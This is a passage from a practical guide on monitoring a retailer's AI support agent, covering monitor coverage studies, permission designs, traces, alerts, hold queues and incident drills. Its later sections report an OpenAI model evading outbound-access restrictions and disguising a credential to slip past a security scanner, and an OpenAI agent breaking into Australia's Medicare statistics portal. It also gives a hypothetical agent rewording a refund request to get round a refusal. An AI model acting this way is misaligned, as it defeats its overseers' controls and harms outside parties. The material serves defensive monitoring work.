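To measure how many of an agent's possible actions a monitor checks, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 kinds of action path (routes from a model's decision to its effect) and eight arrangements of monitors. For each combination, they worked out whether the action would cross a point where a monitor could decide on it.

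| Arrangement | Kinds of path checked | Blocked by a network rule | Depends on the setup | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Tool gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Tool gateway, with other outgoing connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and a tool gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
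| Policy engine inside the process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating system | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An operating-system monitor has the widest coverage but provides the least information about each action. It gets file names and network addresses, mixed with records from unrelated programs. A basic tool gateway covers only one kind of path, but it can read the whole request.

To test these predictions, Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, software that runs the same 15 actions under each arrangement. A separate sensor records what happens in the kernel. They compare the monitor's log with the sensor's record, so a monitor can't pass by logging a refusal that didn't take effect. They ran all eight arrangements with the Pi harness, then repeated the basic gateway test with OpenClaw and got the same counts.

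ActPlane, the operating-system monitor, checked only seven of the 15 actions, far fewer than its position allows. It checked none of the seven tool calls, because a kernel monitor covers only the operations its developers have connected it to. Harness permissions with a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. Together, the two would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not test the combination. This supports their advice to combine harness controls with kernel monitoring.

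They also claim that combining monitors above the kernel adds information but no coverage. This is true for the five of the 15 kinds of path that none of these monitors covers, but it is too strong as a general claim. If a deployer used harness permissions and also blocked other outgoing connections, five kinds of path would be checked and a sixth blocked. They also predict that a gateway alone might cover two kinds of path but that a gateway with harness permissions would not, although adding a second monitor shouldn't remove the first one's coverage.

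The experiment has several limits:

- The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 kinds of path, so most of the table is analysis and not measurement.
- Software replayed the actions without a live model. This made the runs repeatable, but they can't show which paths a real agent would use.
- "Checked" means that the action reached a point where the monitor could decide on it. A monitor with a bad rule could check a $400 refund for a $40 lamp and allow it.
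- None of the eight arrangements includes the business system. A refund that missed every monitor in the table would still have to pass the payment service's own check.

The low totals are a serious concern when an agent writes software and can run any command. They matter less to the retailer because its agent has four tools and no command line, so many of the 15 kinds of path are probably unavailable. The retailer should confirm this from the harness's settings.

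Buyers can also ask suppliers what their monitors miss. HOL publishes a list, the *Non-coverage contract*, of what its product Guard does not cover. According to the list, coverage depends on the harness, its version and the type of event. The list also discusses cases where Guard fails open, meaning that actions go ahead when the monitor can't check them. A supplier that can't produce a similar list may not know its product's gaps.

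### Two published designs

Agentao, the harness that Jin and colleagues describe, checks each tool call against several layers of rules to decide whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person. Fixed safety rules come first, then restrictions for the current run, the deployer's own rules and the rules of the chosen permission mode.

Agentao allows a tool call if no rule applies and the tool doesn't require confirmation. Cedar denies the call by default, which is safer for a support desk. With Agentao's default, a developer could add a tool for changing customers' addresses and forget to write a rule for it, and the agent could use it at once.

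In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a support desk's AI agent may look up a customer and draft a reply, but sending the reply needs a separate decision. The policy allows sending if the call's confidence value is at least 0.9. The model supplies that value as an argument, so it largely controls whether its own reply is reviewed. An agent that has invented a delivery date could still report high confidence. The retailer's rules avoid this weakness by relying on the order record.

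Agentao handles refusals better than Progent does by default, because it tells the model not to attempt the refused action by other means.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for security teams at financial companies. Analysts there may start tasks that use the whole organisation's data, so the design attaches a Security Context to each task, which records the user, their role, the data and tools they may use, and when the permission expires. Later steps can narrow the permission but not widen it.

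The software checks the Security Context at eight points:

- starting an agent
- retrieving documents
- querying a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts
- calling a tool
- reading or writing memory
- producing a finding
- producing a report
- showing results to a user

The software refuses to proceed if the Security Context is missing. The retailer could do the same by giving each ticket a record that names one customer and the permitted tools and expires when the ticket closes. A bug that lost the record would then stop the agent instead of giving it access to every customer.

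Fatouros and colleagues acknowledge that the Security Context doesn't stop harmful actions within the permitted scope, such as a valid tool call based on false data. The design adds human approval for serious actions, but the main agent decides the level of approval each one needs. For the retailer, setting that level with ordinary code, based on the amount and type of action, would be safer.

Neither paper shows that its design works. Jin and colleagues have published their code, so a deployer can try it, but they offer three illustrative examples and no measurements of accuracy or delay. Fatouros and colleagues have no results yet, but they have a better plan for gathering evidence because they set pass marks in advance for 13 tests. In one test, the system must refuse every forbidden attempt at all eight points and record which rule the attempt broke.

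All eight checks also rely on the same core software to enforce them, so they could all fail at once if an intruder took it over. One check in the harness and another in the payment service, under different credentials, would protect the retailer better.

### A layout for the retailer

The retailer has one harness, one model and four tools, so it probably doesn't need a separate model or tool gateway. The harness can remove card numbers before it sends a prompt, and each business system can check its own actions. Not having a gateway also avoids creating another copy of customers' messages. If other departments started running agents, a shared gateway would become more useful.

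| Place | What the monitor checks | What happens if the monitor fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Whether this type of ticket may use the tool, and whether each value comes from its permitted source | The run ends and an employee takes the ticket |
| Order database | Whether the order belongs to the customer on the ticket | The lookup fails and an employee takes the ticket |
| Payment service | The refund rule, earlier refunds, the hourly limit and any approval that the refund needs | Refunds wait |
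| Mail server | One email per ticket, to the address on the customer's account | Emails wait |
| Website | The notice template and the hourly limit | The communications manager publishes by hand |
| Network rules on the harness's machine | Whether the connection goes to the provider or one of the systems the agent needs | The machine makes no outside connections |

The payment company's software may be unable to apply the whole refund rule because it has no access to the courier's records. In that case, the retailer can write a small refund program that holds the only key for issuing refunds. Employees who refund orders by hand would have to use this program too.

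For refunds, this program comes close to a reference monitor. Every refund goes through it because nothing else has the key. The agent can't alter the program if the program runs on a separate machine under credentials the agent doesn't have. The rule for missing parcels has nine conditions, few enough for someone to test each one.

All the monitors in the table fail closed, so an action waits if its monitor can't check it. At 2,000 refunds a day, an hour's outage would delay about 83 refunds on average. Most customers would hardly notice, but an hour of unchecked refunds could repeat a costly fault.

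When checks are spread over six places, their rules can become inconsistent. Suppose the refunds manager lowers the cap for automatic refunds to $80 in the refund program, but the harness still uses $100. The harness would send a $90 refund as a routine request, and the refund program would refuse it for lack of approval. Microsoft describes the same problem, with rules scattered across prompts, application code, filters and policy engines. It proposes a single file, the Agent Control Specification, that defines where, when and how software applies each rule. The retailer could more simply keep its limits in one file that every monitor reads, and let only the owner of each action change that action's limits.

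### The readiness test

A monitor can be running without working, so Toyoda and colleagues test the monitor before each guardscope run by attempting one action that the rules forbid. They start measuring only after the monitor refuses the action and the refusal appears in the log. Otherwise, they might mistake a monitor that hadn't finished starting for one that misses actions.

The retailer can run the same test on its refund program:

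1. Create a test order for a $40 lamp on a test card, and refund it once.
2. Send a second $40 refund request from the harness, without involving the model. If the test relied on the model to make the request, the model might decline and the monitor would never receive it.
3. Confirm that the program refuses, and check the test card's account to make sure no money arrived.
4. Find the record of the refusal. It should show the order, the amount and the condition that failed.
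5. Send a valid refund for another test order and confirm that it succeeds. A program that refused every request after the first refund could pass steps 2 to 4.

The combination of refusal and record helps to locate a fault.

| Result | Record in the log | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Yes, with the right condition | The monitor is ready for this rule |
| Refused | No | Something else stopped the refund, such as an expired key, or the log isn't working |
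| Paid | Yes | The monitor is only observing, or its rule is wrong |
| Paid | No | The request never reached the monitor |

If a test refund is refused and there is no record of why, the refusal is easy to mistake for success. If the cause was an expired key, the next duplicate refund could go through once the key is renewed.

The retailer should test each row of the layout with its own forbidden action. It could try to look up another customer's order, email an address that isn't on the account, publish a notice containing a name, and connect the harness's machine to an address outside the permitted list. It should also send the duplicate refund from the employees' manual refund screen, because a test from the harness doesn't show that manual refunds go through the same check.

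The retailer should repeat the tests whenever someone changes the model, a tool, a rule or a supplier. It should also run them daily, because a supplier can change its software without notice. If a test fails, the owner of the action being monitored should stop that action until the monitor passes.

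## Recording actions, raising alerts, stopping and undoing

A monitor that passes its daily test will still let some wrong refunds and emails through, because they break none of its rules. The retailer has to find out what the workflow did and which customers it affected before it can repair the damage.

### The fields of a trace

An employee who has never seen the lamp ticket should be able to work out from its trace what happened and who was responsible. This requires eight fields.

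| Field | Entry for the lamp refund | Name in OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | One number for the whole run, plus the ticket number | Trace ID, `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Identity and authority | The support agent, with access to this customer's orders until the ticket closes | `gen_ai.agent.id` for the identity |
| Model version | The model the harness requested and the model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
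| Data read | Order 70318 and the courier's record, each with the time of reading | A retrieval span |
| Tool call | Refund, order 70318, $40.00, original card | An `execute_tool` span |
| Rule applied | Missing-parcel rule, version 7, result "allowed" | Retailer's own field |
| Approver | None, because the amount is below $100 | Retailer's own field |
| Confirmed effect | The payment service's confirmation number, amount and time | Retailer's own field |

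OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces. Its traces consist of spans, each recording one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Its conventions for generative AI give these operations standard names, so a company can change its monitoring product without rewriting its harness. The conventions mostly describe models, agents and tools, so the retailer would probably have to define its own fields for rules, approvals and confirmed effects.

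The two model names can differ because a provider may answer a request for a general model name with whichever version is current. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, lists them as separate fields. If refunds start going wrong, the field naming the version that answered shows whether the model had recently changed.

The time of reading matters because records change. If the courier corrects its entry a week after the agent reads it, an employee who sees only the corrected entry will think the agent ignored it.

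The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also gives the span for an ordinary model call "Development" status, although OpenObserve calls the chat conventions mature.

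Renaming a field can break an alert without anyone noticing. According to Greptime (2026), another vendor, version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alert that still searched for the old name would find nothing, which would look the same as a day without incidents. The retailer should record which version of the conventions each trace uses and trigger a test alert after every upgrade.

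By default, the conventions leave out the text of prompts and replies, which often contains personal data. This suits the retailer's plan to keep metadata for every ticket and the text of only a few.

### Comparing traces with business records

The harness writes most of the trace, so a fault in the harness can make the trace wrong too. The retailer therefore has to check its traces against records from other systems, such as the payment company's list of payments and the mail company's delivery reports.

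| Trace | Payment company's list | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of $40 | One payment of $40 | The records agree |
| One refund of $40 | No payment | The confirmation was false, or the payment failed later |
| One refund of $40 | Two payments of $40 | The harness repeated a request |
| One refund of $40 | One payment of $400 | Something changed the amount after the check |
| No refund | One payment of $40 | An employee paid by hand, or a request bypassed the harness |

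The case in the third row can happen even when the model makes no mistake. The harness requests the refund, the payment service pays, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, so the harness tries again. To prevent a second payment, the harness can attach a unique reference to each refund and reuse it for any retry. The payment service can then recognise the repeat.

The retailer has to match individual payments, because totals can hide errors. If one customer gets $40 twice and another gets nothing, the day's totals are still 2,000 refunds and $80,000.

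Emails need the same comparison. A mail server may accept a message and report hours later that delivery failed. If this happened to 0.5% of the retailer's emails, 50 customers a day would not receive the email, even though their traces showed a finished ticket.

Reconciliation also finds actions that no monitor checked, because the payment company's list includes payments that nobody reported. The workflow's other checks all start from something the workflow reported.

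### Log duties under the EU AI Act

Three provisions of the AI Act deal with logs, all for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

Article 12 lists required log fields for remote biometric identification systems, but not for most others. These logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

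Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires of them.

These duties have the same postponed dates as the rest of the high-risk rules, and they probably wouldn't apply to a support desk. Even if they did, a log could meet Article 12 without showing whether a payment went through. And if a cloud host's filter hides an order number, the host may control the only record of what the model received.

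Six months is still a sensible minimum for keeping the eight fields above, without the ticket text. The retailer may delete the text after 30 days, but if it has deleted everything by the eighth week, it can't investigate a fault it discovers then.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose 0.1% of the retailer's 12,020 daily outward actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of these but raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

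- Harmful actions: 12,020 × 0.001 ≈ 12
- Real alerts: 12 × 0.9 ≈ 11
- False alarms: 12,008 × 0.01 ≈ 120
- All alerts: 11 + 120 = 131

Only one alert in 12 is real. An employee who spent five minutes on each alert would need almost 11 hours a day, and about one harmful action would still go unnoticed. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 92% of the time, so alert queues are as tiring as approval queues.

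A monitor that caught every harmful action would add only one real alert a day. Reducing false alarms would help much more. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 23 alerts a day, and nearly half would be real.

Grouping alerts by run also helps. A wrong refund and the email announcing it may each raise an alert, and the employee can handle both together with the whole trace in view. The reduction in alerts is modest on this desk because only the 2,000 refund tickets have two outward actions. Even if both actions always raised an alert together, grouping would reduce 131 alerts only to about 109. The reduction could be far larger for a programming agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a run.

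The retailer should also group alerts by probable cause, such as a template, a rule or a model version. If someone enters the wrong refund period in a template, one group of 60 alerts is easier to understand than 60 separate ones, and its size shows that the fault is spreading.

Ranking by consequence determines who receives an alert and how soon. The figures below assume the same error rates for each type of action.

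| Action | Alerts a day | Real alerts among them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notices | 0.2 | 0.02 | Phone the communications manager at once |
| Refunds | 22 | 2 | Refunds manager reviews them within the hour, largest first |
| Emails | 109 | 9 | Customer support manager reads a grouped list every two hours |

An alert about a notice comes only once every five days, so the communications manager has time to take each one seriously, although nearly all will be false. The system is weakest for emails. A single false email does little harm, but a fault that affects every email could run for two hours before anyone reads the list. Any group of ten or more similar alerts should therefore trigger a phone call as well.

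### When each step looks acceptable

Some harm comes from a series of actions, none of which would justify an alert on its own. Suppose the agent requests a refund for a "missing parcel", and the retailer's rules block it because the courier recorded a delivery. The agent then changes the reason to "damaged goods" and requests the refund again, and it is approved. Both requests have the proper format, and the second may satisfy every condition in its rule. Only someone who saw both would realise that the agent had worked around a refusal.

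OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods, which employees were using internally under monitoring. In one evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, following the rules of a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post to GitHub. It spent about an hour getting past restrictions meant to block outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then published its results.

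In another case, after a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential, the model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI notes that the model wrote in its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the scanner. A person or program reading those comments could have noticed the attempt, which a check on each action alone missed.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it:

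- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then decides whether to continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

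This evidence is encouraging but thin. OpenAI gives no catch rate or false alarm rate, and a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself. One "low-severity" miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran. A rating based on what the command could have done would have been higher.

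The first version of the monitor interrupted users too often, and OpenAI has been tuning it since. The retailer would have the same problem, but its runs are short enough that simple rules could cover most bad sequences. For example, code could pass a ticket to an employee whenever a refund request follows a refusal on the same order. The rule has to search by order number rather than by run, because the second request may come in a new ticket a week later.

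### How many faulty emails escape

Even a good alert arrives after the fault has started. A hold queue gives employees time to cancel the actions still waiting. The number that escape depends on four quantities:

N = r × max(0, d + s − h)

Here r is the number of faulty emails the workflow produces per hour, d is the time from the start of the fault until someone detects it, s is the time it then takes to stop the emails, and h is the length of the hold. The times d, s and h are in hours.

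The emails stop d + s hours after the fault begins. Each email leaves h hours after the workflow writes it, so by then only those written in the first d + s − h hours have left. If the hold h is longer than d + s, none have left, so the result never falls below zero.

The retailer sends 10,000 emails a day, or about 417 an hour. Suppose a fault affects all of them, the customer support manager finds it after two hours, and an engineer takes another half hour to stop the mail. With a 15-minute hold, about 940 faulty emails (417 × 2.25) reach customers.

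| Hold | Faulty emails that escape | Emails waiting at any time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,042 | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 938 | 104 |
| 1 hour | 625 | 417 |
| 2 hours | 208 | 833 |
| 2.5 hours | 0 | 1,042 |

Each extra minute of hold stops about seven more faulty emails from going out, but it also delays every correct email. Some customers will write again while they wait. If 2% did, the retailer would have 200 more tickets a day. An email can also become wrong during the hold, for instance if the lamp arrives an hour after the workflow writes that it is missing, so the harness should check the order record again before it releases an email.

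Faster detection and stopping catch just as many faulty emails as a longer hold, without delaying the correct ones. If a phone call about grouped alerts cut detection to 20 minutes, and the customer support manager could stop the mail herself in 10, a 30-minute hold would catch every faulty email.

A longer hold doesn't reduce the number of emails that escape when customers are the ones who detect the fault. They can't complain about an email until they receive it, so the hold delays their complaints by the same amount. If the first complaint comes two hours after the first faulty email arrives, then d = h + 2 in the formula, and about 1,042 emails escape whether the hold lasts a minute or a day. A hold queue is useful only if something inside the company checks the emails while they wait.

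Refunds can wait longer than emails, because a card refund already takes several days to reach the customer. If the retailer held refunds for 2.5 hours, hardly anyone would notice, and it could cancel a batch of about 208 faulty refunds, worth about $8,300, before paying any. It would also have to hold each customer's confirmation email until the payment goes through.

### Stopping the workflow

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) argues that companies need to know how quickly they can stop an agent. It quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has studied agents that repair failing computer systems, on how an agent can make things worse by acting on one wrong decision. An agent that makes a mistake should therefore not be the one to fix it. If the retailer's agent discovered that it had sent 500 false emails, it might send 500 corrections that were also false.

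Each owner in the retailer's responsibility table needs a switch that stops one kind of action, so that a fault in the emails doesn't also hold up refunds. The switch should work in the business system, because a switch in the harness may fail along with the harness. To stop emails, the customer support manager would:

1. Stop the mail server from releasing the hold queue.
2. Withdraw the workflow's credential for sending mail, which also stops any automatic retries.
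3. Pause the runs in progress and direct new tickets to employees.
4. Save a copy of the queue and the traces before anyone changes a setting.

The first step should take one click, and she can leave the others to an engineer.

Stopping the workflow halfway leaves some tickets unfinished. The payment service may have refunded the $40 for the lamp while the email about the refund is still waiting to be sent. Employees can find these tickets by searching for traces with a confirmed refund and no delivered email. Otherwise the customer may ask again, and an employee may refund her a second time by hand.

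The retailer has to sort the queued emails before restarting the mail server. Otherwise, the server will send every faulty email that the hold caught.

### Undoing what has happened

A rollback returns software or data to an earlier state, and it works well for the workflow's own settings. If the retailer keeps every version of its instructions, templates, rules and model settings, it can return to last week's version in minutes. It may not be able to return to last week's model, because the provider decides how long each model version stays available.

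Data is harder to roll back. If the retailer restored the whole order database to its state at nine o'clock, it would lose every correct order since then. PocketOS lost three months of bookings this way until its host recovered them. If a fault changed 50 records, it is better to restore only those records, using the old values from the traces.

The retailer cannot undo a sent email, so it can only take a compensating action, a new action that offsets as much of the harm as possible.

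| Fault | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The workflow pays a refund twice | Ask the customer to return the second payment | Some customers won't |
| An email promises a voucher that doesn't exist | Honour the promise or send a correction | Some customers have already acted on it |
| A notice names the wrong region | Publish a corrected notice in the same places | Copies of the first notice |
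| An email discloses another customer's address | Tell both customers and ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient knows the address |

How much effort should go into prevention depends on the last column. OpenAI quickly closed its model's post on GitHub, but other people had already read it. Six later record entries in the contest cite the post, and another company's model found it and used its method too. The copies did little harm, but if the post had contained customers' addresses, closing it would have been just as ineffective.

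The retailer should write down its compensating actions in advance, with a draft letter for each row and a rule about who may spend money on corrections. Otherwise, employees under pressure may choose the quickest repair. For example, charging 200 customers' cards to recover duplicate refunds would be fast, but many customers would dispute the charge.

### The Medicare portal

All the times in the escape formula were short compared with those in a case made public in September 2026. An OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model and had asked it to research public spending on medicines. When the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian institute, it turned to the portal, found a way to run commands on the server,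 and copied internal files and unpublished statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

Most of the times below come from documents tabled in Australia's parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The last date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

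| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | An employee reads the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 89 |
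| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |

OpenAI and Services Australia both failed to detect the incident for the first 55 days. OpenAI had records of what its agent did, but found the incident only when it went back through billions of training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. A company that deleted such records after 30 days could not have found it at all. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the access.

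OpenAI then waited 29 days to tell the agencies, which was a failure of reporting. It explained that it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give them a detailed account, which is understandable, but the delay did not produce a complete one. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. An early report can cause needless alarm, but a first report will probably need correcting whenever it goes out, so holding it back for a month gains little. The vulnerability also stayed open during the delay, since the agency didn't know about it and could not repair it.

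OpenAI has since accepted that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. This allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. This is only one case, but it suggests that the earlier delays were avoidable.

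The recipient also lost time. OpenAI wrote to a public tip address that Services Australia checked once a day, and the message then took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The retailer should exchange direct security contacts with each supplier and test its own inbox, since a warning from its payment company could also sit unread over a weekend.

Australia may turn some of this into law. On 10 November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, and another is legal protection for people who report incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) describes immediate reporting as a future requirement. But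 EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

The retailer can set its own deadlines for reporting faults without waiting for a law to require them. It could tell the affected supplier or customer within a day of finding a fault, even if it knows only what happened and when. The first message should separate what the retailer has confirmed from what it is still checking, name a person who can answer questions, and give a date for the next update. If the fault exposed personal data, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for telling the authorities may also apply.

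### A drill with pass marks

The retailer can't know its detection and stopping times until it measures them. It can do this with a drill that plants two faults in the live workflow without touching real customers:

1. Create 200 test tickets whose email addresses and payment cards belong to the retailer.
2. Make a copy of the refund email that promises the money within five hours instead of five working days, and have the harness use it only for the test tickets.
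3. Send the tickets through the workflow over half an hour, mixed with the real ones. This is roughly the normal rate of 417 emails an hour.
4. Pay one of the test refunds twice, directly through the payment company, so that the second payment has no trace.
5. Send a warning to the retailer's security inbox from an outside address, as a supplier would.
6. Record the time of each response, but don't help.

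Only the organiser and one senior manager should know the date. The employees who respond should use the real switch, even though this delays genuine emails for a few minutes, because a switch that works on test emails may not work on genuine ones.

The pass marks below assume a hold of 45 minutes for emails.

| What the organiser measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time from the first faulty email to the phone call | 20 minutes or less |
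| Time from the phone call until emails stop leaving | 10 minutes or less |
| Faulty emails that leave the hold queue | None |
| List of affected customers | Ready within an hour, with all the affected test accounts and nobody else |
| Duplicate refund | Reconciliation finds it by the next morning |
| Correction to customers | Ready to send within four hours |
| Message to the security inbox | An employee replies within an hour |
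| Restart | Every genuine email leaves once, and no faulty one leaves |

The first two marks total 30 minutes, which leaves 15 minutes to spare. If the drill takes 70 minutes instead, the formula gives 417 × 25/60 ≈ 174 escaped emails for a real fault of the same kind. The retailer would then need a hold of more than 70 minutes until it could respond faster.

The retailer should run the drill every three months, including at least one Sunday night a year. A team that passes on a Tuesday morning may fail at the weekend because the customer support manager is away and her deputy has never used the switch. Until the deputy passes too, the retailer can set the mail server to hold all of the workflow's weekend emails until an employee releases them on Monday.
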